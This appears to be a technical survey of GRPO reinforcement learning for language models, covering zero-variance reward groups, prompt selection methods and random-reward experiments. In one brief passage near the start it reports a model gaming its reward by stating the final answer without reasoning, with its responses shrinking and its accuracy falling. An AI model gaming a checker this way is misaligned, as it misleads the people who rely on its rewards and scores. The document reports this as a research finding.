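When a model seldom solves a problem, useful groups are rare, but the update from each one is large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single success in a group of G answers has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64.

The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 in a group with one success and to 8 in an evenly split group. The group with one success therefore gets about two-thirds as much total weight in the policy update, even though its reward variance is only 44% as large.

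The average update across all groups still shrinks as the success probability p falls. The factor √(p(1 − p)) in *Goldilocks RL* describes groups large enough that their share of successes is close to p. With eight answers and a very small p, the chance of any success is about 8p, so the average update shrinks in proportion to p rather than √p.

A large update is dangerous when the model succeeded by accident. In one of the single-problem runs, the model trained on a geometry question and earned its reward by stating the answer, 40, with no reasoning. The checker looks only at the final answer, so the guess received the same reward as a valid solution would have. Over 58 training steps, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

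### How common these groups are

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, analysed the logs of a GRPO run on MATH with eight rollouts per prompt. They found zero-variance groups in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or 59%, and these groups used more than 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% near the end. They conclude that a model doesn't outgrow the problem, but the share can also rise because the model is improving and gets all eight rollouts right on more prompts. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of prompts with only right answers kept increasing during training.

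The share of prompts on which every attempt earns the same reward can be higher outside maths. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two models to call software tools and found that attempts earned different rewards on only about 20% of prompts. For one of the models, that was after they had removed prompts that were too easy or too hard.

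In tasks with many steps, most early attempts fail. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted several such tasks before it had learned much. It failed in 96.5% of attempts, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success.

Zero-variance groups also make the update noisier. If 59% of the groups in a batch of 256 prompts have zero variance, only about 105 prompts contribute to the reward-driven part of the update, and the noise relative to the signal is about 1.6 times as large as it would be if all 256 contributed.

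In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained with two variants of GRPO, one stronger than the other, to look for an effect on test scores. At each checkpoint, they recorded the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the test score as a fraction of the better variant's score at that point. The correlation between the two was −0.86. This doesn't establish that groups of failed rollouts caused the lower scores, because a model that is better at maths for any other reason will also fail fewer problems outright. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs would.

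### Replacing the groups or avoiding them

Dropping zero-variance groups would by itself change little except the size of the update, since their advantages are already zero. DAPO drops these groups and replaces them through dynamic sampling, which keeps sampling prompts until every group in the batch contains at least one right answer and one wrong answer. If a share z of groups have zero variance, filling a batch takes 1/(1 − z) times as many rollouts on average, or about 2.4 times as many when z is 59%.

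*DAPO* reports that training reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling. It also argues that the extra rollouts may add little time, because a system that has to wait for the longest answer in each batch can generate many shorter ones while it waits.

In *LEEPS*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared dynamic sampling with methods that choose prompts before generating any answers. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on the same problems and averaged the scores from six maths tests.

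| Method | Score, 1.5B | Rollouts | Hours | Score, 7B | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 573,000 | 6.8 | 45.2 | 369,000 | 12.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0 | 1,260,000 | 10.4 | 45.6 | 768,000 | 16.4 |
| MoPPS | 38.0 | 573,000 | 7.0 | 45.8 | 369,000 | 12.7 |
| DPS | 38.2 | 573,000 | 7.0 | 45.8 | 369,000 | 12.7 |
| LEEPS | 39.2 | 573,000 | 6.8 | 47.5 | 369,000 | 12.1 |

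Dynamic sampling more than doubled the number of rollouts, which is consistent with all attempts earning the same reward on just over half of the prompts. Training time rose by only 53% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one, so DAPO's argument about time is partly right. Dynamic sampling improved on GRPO by 1.0 points for the smaller model and 0.4 points for the larger one.

MoPPS and DPS predict from earlier attempts which prompts will produce both right and wrong answers. DPS predicts this well but keeps returning to a small subset of the prompts, while MoPPS covers more of them but wastes more rollouts early on. Liang and colleagues propose LEEPS, which divides the prompts into two pools. One contains prompts whose latest group had mixed rewards, and LEEPS weights these by a(1 − a) when sampling, where a is the success rate in that group. The other contains prompts that are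 new or whose latest group had equal rewards. For these, LEEPS estimates a success rate from the results on similar prompts, using the model's internal representations to measure similarity. It then adjusts the mix of the two pools so that about 90% of groups should have mixed rewards.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, train a separate small network to predict the model's success rate on each prompt. Once this predictor has trained for 100 steps, they keep only prompts with a predicted rate between 0.2 and 0.8. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 37.9% on five maths tests and used 528 hours of processor time, while the full DAPO system averaged 39.8% and used 905 hours. Adding the predictor to plain GRPO raised its average to 39.4% and took 530 hours. Replacing DAPO's dynamic sampling with the predictor, while keeping its other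 changes, gave an average of 40.3%, also in 530 hours. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems, however, the predictor raised GRPO's score by only 0.3 points.

For tool-calling, a simpler rule may be enough. Liu, Qian and colleagues skip a prompt for a pass or two through the data once the model has solved it in every rollout. They found that the model usually solved such prompts in every rollout again on the next pass, with a probability above 0.8 in one task and 0.9 in the other for most of training.

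*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that after about 75 steps, a model improved less with dynamic sampling than without it. It suggests this is because dynamic sampling's filter can remove all the right answers to a hard prompt and leave only the wrong ones. That can't happen under DAPO's rule, which discards whole groups and keeps only those that contain a right answer.

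*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a stronger objection. Because every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, DAPO discards most groups for very hard and very easy prompts, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. The discarded groups would have taught the model nothing under plain GRPO either, so DAPO loses no signal from hard problems, but it does replace them in the batch with easier ones.

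Problems of medium difficulty seem to provide most of the benefit. The experiments on sample difficulty included training on separate parts of MATH, divided by how the untrained model did in eight attempts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 36.1% over five tests before training. It averaged 47.6% after training on problems with mixed results, 46.7% after training on the full set and 35.5% after training on problems it had failed every time.

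Selecting problems also helped on more varied tasks. *R1-Code-Interpreter* describes training models to solve reasoning and planning tasks using code. Plain GRPO raised the average score by 27.4 points when training on one task, but by only 3.3 points on 107 tasks, many of which the model almost never solved. In the revised method, the model first attempted each problem using several strategies. Training then started with the problems that had the most mixed results and added the others in stages. Across three model sizes, this increased the average gain from reinforcement learning from 3.4% to 9.3%.

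### Giving some problems more attempts

Reinforce-Ada keeps hard problems in the batch and samples more answers to them. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raises the chance of at least one success from 57% to 81%.

AERO, the method in *Train Less, Learn More*, makes room for such extra attempts by giving other problems fewer. It has an average budget of 16 rollouts per problem but starts with eight. If all eight fail, it adds two at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. This raised the proportion of problems with at least one success by 26%. AERO then discards many of the wrong answers, so a problem that began with eight failures may contribute one right answer with an advantage of +1 and one wrong answer with −1. Without the discarding, the right answer's advantage would be several times as large as each wrong answer's.

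Zhang and colleagues report that AERO cut total computation by 48% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47% for a larger one, with slightly higher test accuracy than GRPO. Since the rollout budget was the same, the reduction comes mostly from updating the model on fewer answers, an average of 4.6 per problem instead of 16.

Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, treat failed problems in the opposite way. Their method, VIGOR, samples a few answers to every prompt in a batch, keeps the prompts whose rewards vary most, gives those more rollouts and repeats the selection. A problem whose first few attempts all fail has zero reward variance, so it is among the first that VIGOR drops, whereas AERO would give it the spare rollouts. AERO's choice helps if the model can nearly solve the failed problems. Eight more attempts will include a success more often than not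 if the success rate is 10%, but almost never if it is 0.1%.

VIGOR reached a target accuracy in maths with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO and two other methods. On a coding test, it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer rollouts. Jiang and colleagues observed that with two small models, the first pass through the data produced about 80% of the total improvement. Methods that rely on records of earlier attempts can't select prompts well until the second pass, after most of that improvement has happened.

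The best place to save computation depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues found that generating answers took at least half of the training time in a maths run. In the tool-calling experiments, updating the model took three to five times as long as generating the answers, so discarding some answers before the update helped.

### Scoring answers whose rewards are equal

Another approach gives answers nonzero scores even when their rewards are equal. AERO does this for problems that still have no success after the extra attempts. It estimates the success rate as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), which is 0.1 after eight failures, and uses this estimate in place of the group's mean. Every failed answer then scores slightly below zero, and the update makes them less likely.

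This provides very little information. The gradient of the log-probability, Z, averages to zero over all the answers the model might give, so

−E[Z | wrong] = p/(1 − p) × E[Z | right]

Making wrong answers less likely therefore favours right ones on average, but only in proportion to p/(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, this is about 1%. If the model can't solve the problem at all, the average effect is zero, and the model only drifts randomly, as it does under a constant reward.

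Two methods add information by giving the tokens in an answer different scores. RL-ZVP, described by Thanh-Long Le and colleagues in *No Prompt Left Behind* (2026), bases the scores on the model's *entropy* at each token, which measures how evenly its probabilities were spread over the possible next tokens. EP-GRPO also compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, it gives the largest penalties to tokens that the model has become more confident about. In both methods, the equal rewards determine only the sign of the scores, and the model's own probabilities determine how the scores differ between tokens.

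Yu and colleagues support their approach with two measurements. Replacing the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in correct solutions reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5% with the lowest. A language model that checked the individual steps in wrong solutions judged 51.5% of them correct, and GRPO penalises those steps along with the mistakes. But neither measurement shows that entropy or growing confidence can tell a mistaken step from a correct one. Yu and colleagues also report higher accuracy than GRPO on maths tests, which is indirect evidence that the scores help.

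TRCA instead relies on outside evidence, and applies to agents that act in an environment. Before training, a language model lists conditions for each type of task, such as finding a relevant object or completing a required operation. Each step earns points for the conditions it meets, with an additional reward the first time the agent meets a condition, and loses points for invalid actions. Failed attempts can therefore earn different scores. Human annotators and a language model had already found signs of useful progress in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts.

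The first-time reward is the change in a running total, which resembles a difference in potential. Since this total isn't zero at the end of the episode, the rewards don't cancel, and the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

On simulated household tasks that involve cleaning an object, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with TRCA succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% when trained with GRPO. An earlier method that assigns credit in hindsight reached 97.6% on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues report clearer gains on online shopping tasks, where a larger model trained with TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher than with competing methods.

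### Hints and partial solutions

A developer can also change the problem so that the model sometimes succeeds. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepare a chain of smaller questions that lead up to each hard problem without revealing any answers. If the model solves the original problem in fewer than half of its eight attempts, it tries again with the chain in the prompt, and the checker also marks its answers to the smaller questions.

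Half of the reward depends on the smaller questions and half on the final answer. A smaller question counts only if the model has answered all the earlier ones correctly. With four questions, getting the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, even if the fourth is right. The final answer counts only if all four are right. This rule prevents the model from earning points by guessing later answers, and it gives different rewards to attempts that all fail the main problem.

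After this stage, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% on four tests of maths and science. GRPO with the usual reward reached 55.8% on the same training budget as SCOPE-RL's two stages combined. The tests used ordinary problems without chains, so what the model learned with the hints carried over. The method requires someone to generate and check the chains beforehand, and it samples each hard problem twice. The chains also gave the model information about how to solve the problems, which the GRPO model never received, so the gain doesn't come only from more varied rewards.

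The experiments on sample difficulty included a less resource-intensive alternative. The researchers took problems that the model had failed eight times, replaced a number in each with an unknown, supplied the original answer and asked for the missing number. A model trained on these reversed problems averaged 36.9% across five tests, compared with 31.9% for one trained on the originals.

### Small tests on a few models

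Most of these gains come from researchers testing their own methods on maths problems, usually with Qwen models. Results outside these conditions don't always show the same gains. In the experiments on sample difficulty, GRPO on the full MATH training set raised the scores of both Qwen models but slightly lowered the average score of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, from 21.3% to 20.8%. Choosing the best problems only brought that model's average back to its starting level.

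Many of the differences are also small compared with the noise. AIME 2024, a maths competition test, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises an average over five tests by 0.67 points. The smaller Qwen model's average was only 0.45 points higher after training on problems with mixed results than after training on the full set. The same study gives two sets of results for the smaller model trained on the full set, and its accuracy on AMC, another competition test, is 41.0% in one and 50.8% in the other.

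Prompts and random seeds also affect scores. Liu and colleagues found that scores on conversations with several turns could shift by up to about 3% with the random seed. Adding a few instructions to the prompt improved one Qwen model's scores by at least as much as researchers usually attribute to reinforcement learning.

### Problems the model never solves

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so its chance of producing a right answer is never exactly zero. Saying that a model "never solves" a problem can only mean that it failed in some number of attempts. After 512 failures with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). At that rate, about one in 20 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems well beyond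 those it could initially solve, or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

The best-known evidence for the second view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025). The paper compares models by *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models they started from when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. Given enough attempts, the base models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

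A model can reach a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and for most of these problems they found at least one valid solution. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a random guess won't pass the tests.

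Zero-variance groups may help explain why trained models lose the ability to solve some problems. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 4% chance of containing a success. Training on that problem therefore rarely reinforces the right answer, while updates from other problems keep changing the parameters that answer depends on.

The more recent single-problem experiments support the same view. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of the ten hard problems, and on each of ten easy and ten medium ones. None of the 30 trained models solved any of the MATH-500 problems that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts. However, training on one problem is a weak test of what a long and varied run could do.

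Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tried such a run in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference model so that the penalty didn't limit how far the policy could change. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. But on some maths tests, pass@k with many attempts stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

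It is hard to tell from familiar tasks whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills, because nobody knows exactly what the model saw beforehand. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing their own functions for transforming text. They first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model could then handle longer combinations that it had never practised. Supervised finetuning, which trains a model on example answers instead of on rewards, didn't achieve this with the same combinations. Reinforcement learning had taught the model a general way to combine skills it already had.

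In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on families of programming problems that the models had failed on every one of many attempts. The researchers first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, so that failed programs earned different rewards. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. After a long period with almost no reward, the models' success rates rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

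*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns and identifies 13 that were almost absent early in training but later became associated with reasoning. The researchers regard these as abilities that reinforcement learning created. This is weaker evidence of new abilities than solving new problems. One of the 13 responds to the phrase that introduces the final answer, which may reflect a formatting habit. The researchers derived the patterns from the trained model, so their method could have missed earlier forms of the same abilities.

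Under the equations, a model can learn to solve a problem on which it has never earned a reward if training on other problems changes shared parameters in a way that helps. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 10% of the time and a hard one once in 10,000 attempts, and that one shared parameter adds equally to the log-odds of solving each. Training on the easy problem alone raises its success rate to 99%. The hard problem's success rate then rises to about 8%, and the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success rises from 0.08% to about 50%. The model can then learn from the hard problem directly. If the two problems shared no parameters, the hard problem's success rate would still be one in 10,000.

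## Experiments that train language models on random rewards

Zero-variance groups teach a model nothing because their rewards are all equal. When a coin flip decides each reward, the rewards usually differ, but the differences are unrelated to the answers. In a group of 16 answers, all the coins agree only about once in 33,000 groups, so GRPO computes nonzero advantages for nearly every group. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, these advantages are of ordinary size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the random advantages have an average size of about 0.97.

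A random reward has zero between-action variance, so the average update before clipping is also zero. Single updates still move the policy, which drifts as it does under a constant reward without a baseline. If a model trained this way improves reliably, something other than the reward must be giving the updates a consistent direction.

### A gain of 21 points from coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Between runs, they changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows the gains after 300 steps.

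| Which answers earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong answer the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Each answer with probability 0.5, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer with something in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5 also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one prompt in each batch of 64 has a rewarded answer, so most updates come from a single group of answers. At a probability of zero, the rewards within each group were equal and the model didn't change, as follows from the equations.

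Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when trained on random rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smaller version of the main model, improved with random rewards, but more slowly than the main model.

An explanation of these results has to cover both what moved the policy in a consistent direction and why that direction raised the scores of some models and not others. Several competing accounts cover only one of these questions, so more than one account can be right.

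### How clipping can move a policy

Clipping was the first proposed explanation for how random rewards could push a model in a consistent direction. It limits ρ, the ratio of a token's updated probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. PPO and GRPO maximise the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where A is the advantage and clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Shao and colleagues used ε = 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

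The ratio can leave this range because the program makes several updates from each batch. In their set-up, 64 prompts with 16 answers each give 1,024 answers, and the program uses 128 per update, for eight updates. Every ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, but by the eighth the ratios for some tokens have changed considerably.

When a token's probability ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, random positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping removes the gradient for positive advantages but keeps it for negative ones, so the updates lower the token's probability on average. Below 0.8, clipping removes the gradient for negative advantages but keeps it for positive ones, so the updates raise the probability on average. Clipping therefore tends to move a token's probability back towards its value when the model wrote the answer.

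Shao and colleagues point out that this affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, and give an example with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.02.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampled | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Upper limit (× 1.2) | 1.02 | 0.024 |
| Lower limit (× 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.016 |
| Average push above the upper limit | none, since no probability exceeds 1 | down |
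| Average push below the lower limit | up | up |

Clipping pushes the likely token's probability back up if random updates lower it too far, but doesn't push it down if they raise it. For the unlikely token, clipping counteracts changes in both directions, and a rise in probability of only 0.004 triggers it. Over many batches, the policy should concentrate on what it already tended to write.

### Training with clipping switched off

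If clipping supplies the direction, removing it should remove the gain. Shao and colleagues removed it by deleting it from the code, enlarging the portion of answers used for each update, or shrinking the batch. The last two leave one update per batch, so the ratio is always 1 and is never clipped. In their first comparison, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it, and only the run with clipping improved reliably.

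Repeating the unclipped runs with different random seeds made the result less clear. With one update per batch, accuracy stayed in a steady range, but these runs had only an eighth as many updates, which could also explain why they changed so little. With clipping deleted from the code, results differed greatly between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The original paper left the exact mechanism to future work, and in 2025 Shao and colleagues called the clipping bias explanation a conjecture, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation.

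Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same main settings and came to the opposite conclusion. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also derived a bound showing that, in these settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

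The bound is weaker evidence than it looks, because random rewards give the unclipped part a random sign. Its total effect therefore grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one-seventeenth as large would have as large a total effect after about 290 updates, and 300 training steps contain 2,400 updates. The runs that improved without clipping are much better evidence, because clipping can't have caused their gains.

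Chen and colleagues also tested whether falling entropy, a sign that the policy is becoming more certain, explains the improvement. Entropy fell in the clipped runs, consistent with the idea that clipping concentrates the policy, but it rose in unclipped runs that improved. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. They also give an example in which falling entropy led to a worse policy. So clipping seems to make a policy more certain, but greater certainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better score.

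### Python, memorised problems and answer formats

Strengthening a model's existing habits raises its test score only if those habits are good. Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers even though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have accounted for about 10 of the 21.4 points gained.

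Shao and colleagues also induced the code-writing habit directly. Making the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. One version of OLMo 2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers but was less accurate with code than without it, so strengthening the habit could hardly help. Code writing accounts well for the difference between model families, but it can't be the only habit involved, because the reward for matching wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score just as much when it was withheld from any answer containing Python.

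Another possible explanation is that the model had memorized test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, against 2.4% for Llama. On a test released in 2025, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem. This contrast is hard to explain unless MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

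The gains on the AIME competition fit this account. Given 60% of a problem, the Qwen model could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which were newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, whose gains ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. These figures are noisy because each year has only 30 problems.

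Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination, not mathematical strength. But long arithmetic expressions aren't just newer than MATH-500 problems; they are also a different kind of problem. A habit that helps with word problems, such as setting them out as code, may add little when the problem is already a formula. The experiment shows that the gain doesn't carry over to this task, but not which difference is responsible.

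The third possibility is that the model learned to handle the test's format. In *Spurious Rewards*, the starting score comes from a prompt in Qwen's official style. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks a message as part of a conversation, substantially lowers the scores of Qwen models that haven't been trained on conversations. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when they compared the final score with the model's score before random-reward training and without the template. The version already trained on conversations gained little from random rewards, as one would expect if the gains in other versions came mostly from adapting to the format.

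*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original experiment, gives an example of this sensitivity. It reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Better prompts, better extraction of the final answer from the text and the recommended sampling settings could have produced similar gains to those reported, without training. Chen and colleagues cite a similar argument by Oertell and others, whose random-reward runs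 didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

The format account explains only part of the result. Training changed the model's parameters and improved its answers under the original prompt, so something must have moved the policy towards the better format.

### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose that a model benefits from random rewards if it already gets most answers right. If n of 16 answers are right and the rewards are correct, subtracting the group average from each right answer's reward gives a total of n(16 − n)/16. Chen and colleagues define "damage" as the amount of this total lost under random rewards. They prove that the average damage is also n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are.

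The smaller loss is supposed to explain why strong models improve, but it gives no reason for improvement, because the average damage equals the entire total that correct rewards would have provided. The right answers are left with zero on average, for every n. A model with 14 right answers loses less only because correct rewards would have provided less, and a model with two right answers loses exactly the same amount. Chen and colleagues add that strong models lose more from right answers that miss a reward than from wrong answers that get one, but this divides up the loss without changing the total. The variance of the damage also shrinks as n approaches 16, so the calculation does help explain why strong models have smoother training curves.

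Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the theoretical model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on a stronger model's answers improved with random rewards, although ordinary Llama models don't. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients grew out of control and performance collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also have been trained on the test questions, didn't achieve similar gains. These results are good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen models but poor evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

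### New problems and repeated runs

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated school arithmetic problems to avoid leaked answers. They trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. The developers pre-trained it mostly on web text, then mid-trained it on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture.

At the end of pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Early in mid-training, it solved 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The gain didn't persist through mid-training. Across 12 checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to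 +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Since the problems were new, the model can't have memorised their answers. It may still have seen many problems of the same type, because the mid-training mixture included material aimed at particular tasks.

In another experiment relevant to the strength account, they saved a fixed set of answers with random rewards attached and trained both checkpoints on that same set. The table shows the average gain over 16 runs.

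| Source of the answers | Gain of the pre-training checkpoint | Gain of the mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance is the same within each row, so it can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint gained more. The gain seems to depend on what a model has already learned as well as on the quality of the sampled answers.

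The prompt also affects the results. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, which left nothing to solve, and ran 32 seeds with and without the instruction to solve a maths problem. The checkpoint scored 20.5% before training. Runs without the instruction stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation, but the best run with it ended at 68.5%. Random updates can apparently strengthen a way of responding to maths instructions that then helps with real questions.

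Many of the paper's most prominent figures are for the best run and need to be read with care. The coin flips contain no information about the right answers, but picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses those answers. Averages over all the runs don't have this problem.

### What this does to the theory

Random rewards still give a zero average update when there is no clipping. Clipping adds a term that depends on the policy's own probabilities. The experiments therefore show that an algorithm can move a policy in a consistent direction without any information from the reward.

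These experiments don't show that random rewards identify good answers. Mao and colleagues prove that rewards can't do so when they are drawn independently of everything the model does. Replacing the answer key would change the test score, but not the rewards, the updates or the trained model. Whether the training helps therefore depends on what the model already tended to do.

Average accuracy can also change when the average update is zero. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and random updates are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of a right answer by 2. Its accuracy becomes either 45% or 1.5%, which average 23%. The average log-odds haven't changed, but accuracy had more room to rise than to fall. From a start of 90%, the same updates would lower the average to 77%. This effect might contribute to gains like those of the mid-training checkpoint, where half the runs rose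 steeply and the rest stayed low. It can't explain a consistent rise from 65% to 76%, because above 50% it lowers average accuracy.

Studies that corrupt the reward by varying amounts agree better with the simple theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys several of them. If a checker inverts its verdict on a share f of questions, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2f. One of the surveyed studies used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. With verdicts inverted on 40% of questions, which leaves a fifth of the signal, the model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when none were inverted. At 50%, where the average signal is zero, the model learned nothing. PPO also clips its updates, so this result shows that clipping doesn't always produce a gain.

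Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised the share of its answers that contained Python code, and the share stayed high. With correct rewards, the share rose sharply, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This suggests that the model learned something more from correct rewards after its initial shift toward code.

### Which controls separate the accounts

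| Control | What it can rule out | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping off, same number of updates | Clipping as the only source of direction | Some unclipped runs improved for both Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues |
| Problems newer than the model | Memorised answers | No reliable gain for Wu and colleagues; gains at some checkpoints for Mao and colleagues |
| Several model families | A peculiarity of Qwen | Little or no gain for most Llama and OLMo models; gains for a distilled Llama and some OLMo checkpoints |
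| Best prompt for the untrained model | Adaptation to the test's format | Most of the apparent gain on MATH-500 disappears |
| Many seeds, with averages | Lucky runs | Large differences between runs, and some average losses |

Clipping can't be the only cause of the gains, since some models improved without it, and memorised answers can't explain gains on newly generated problems. Both factors could still have mattered in the original experiment, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested on problems it could partly recite, with a prompt that limited its performance.

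The main experiments in these studies vary one or two of the conditions at a time, often on different models and tasks. A more decisive test would be to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly written word problems, with and without clipping, using the prompt on which the untrained model does best. Both conditions would use the same number of updates, and the results would be averaged over a few dozen seeds. If the average gain remained only with clipping, that would support the original explanation. If it remained in both conditions, it would have to come from how random updates interact with what the model learned before.
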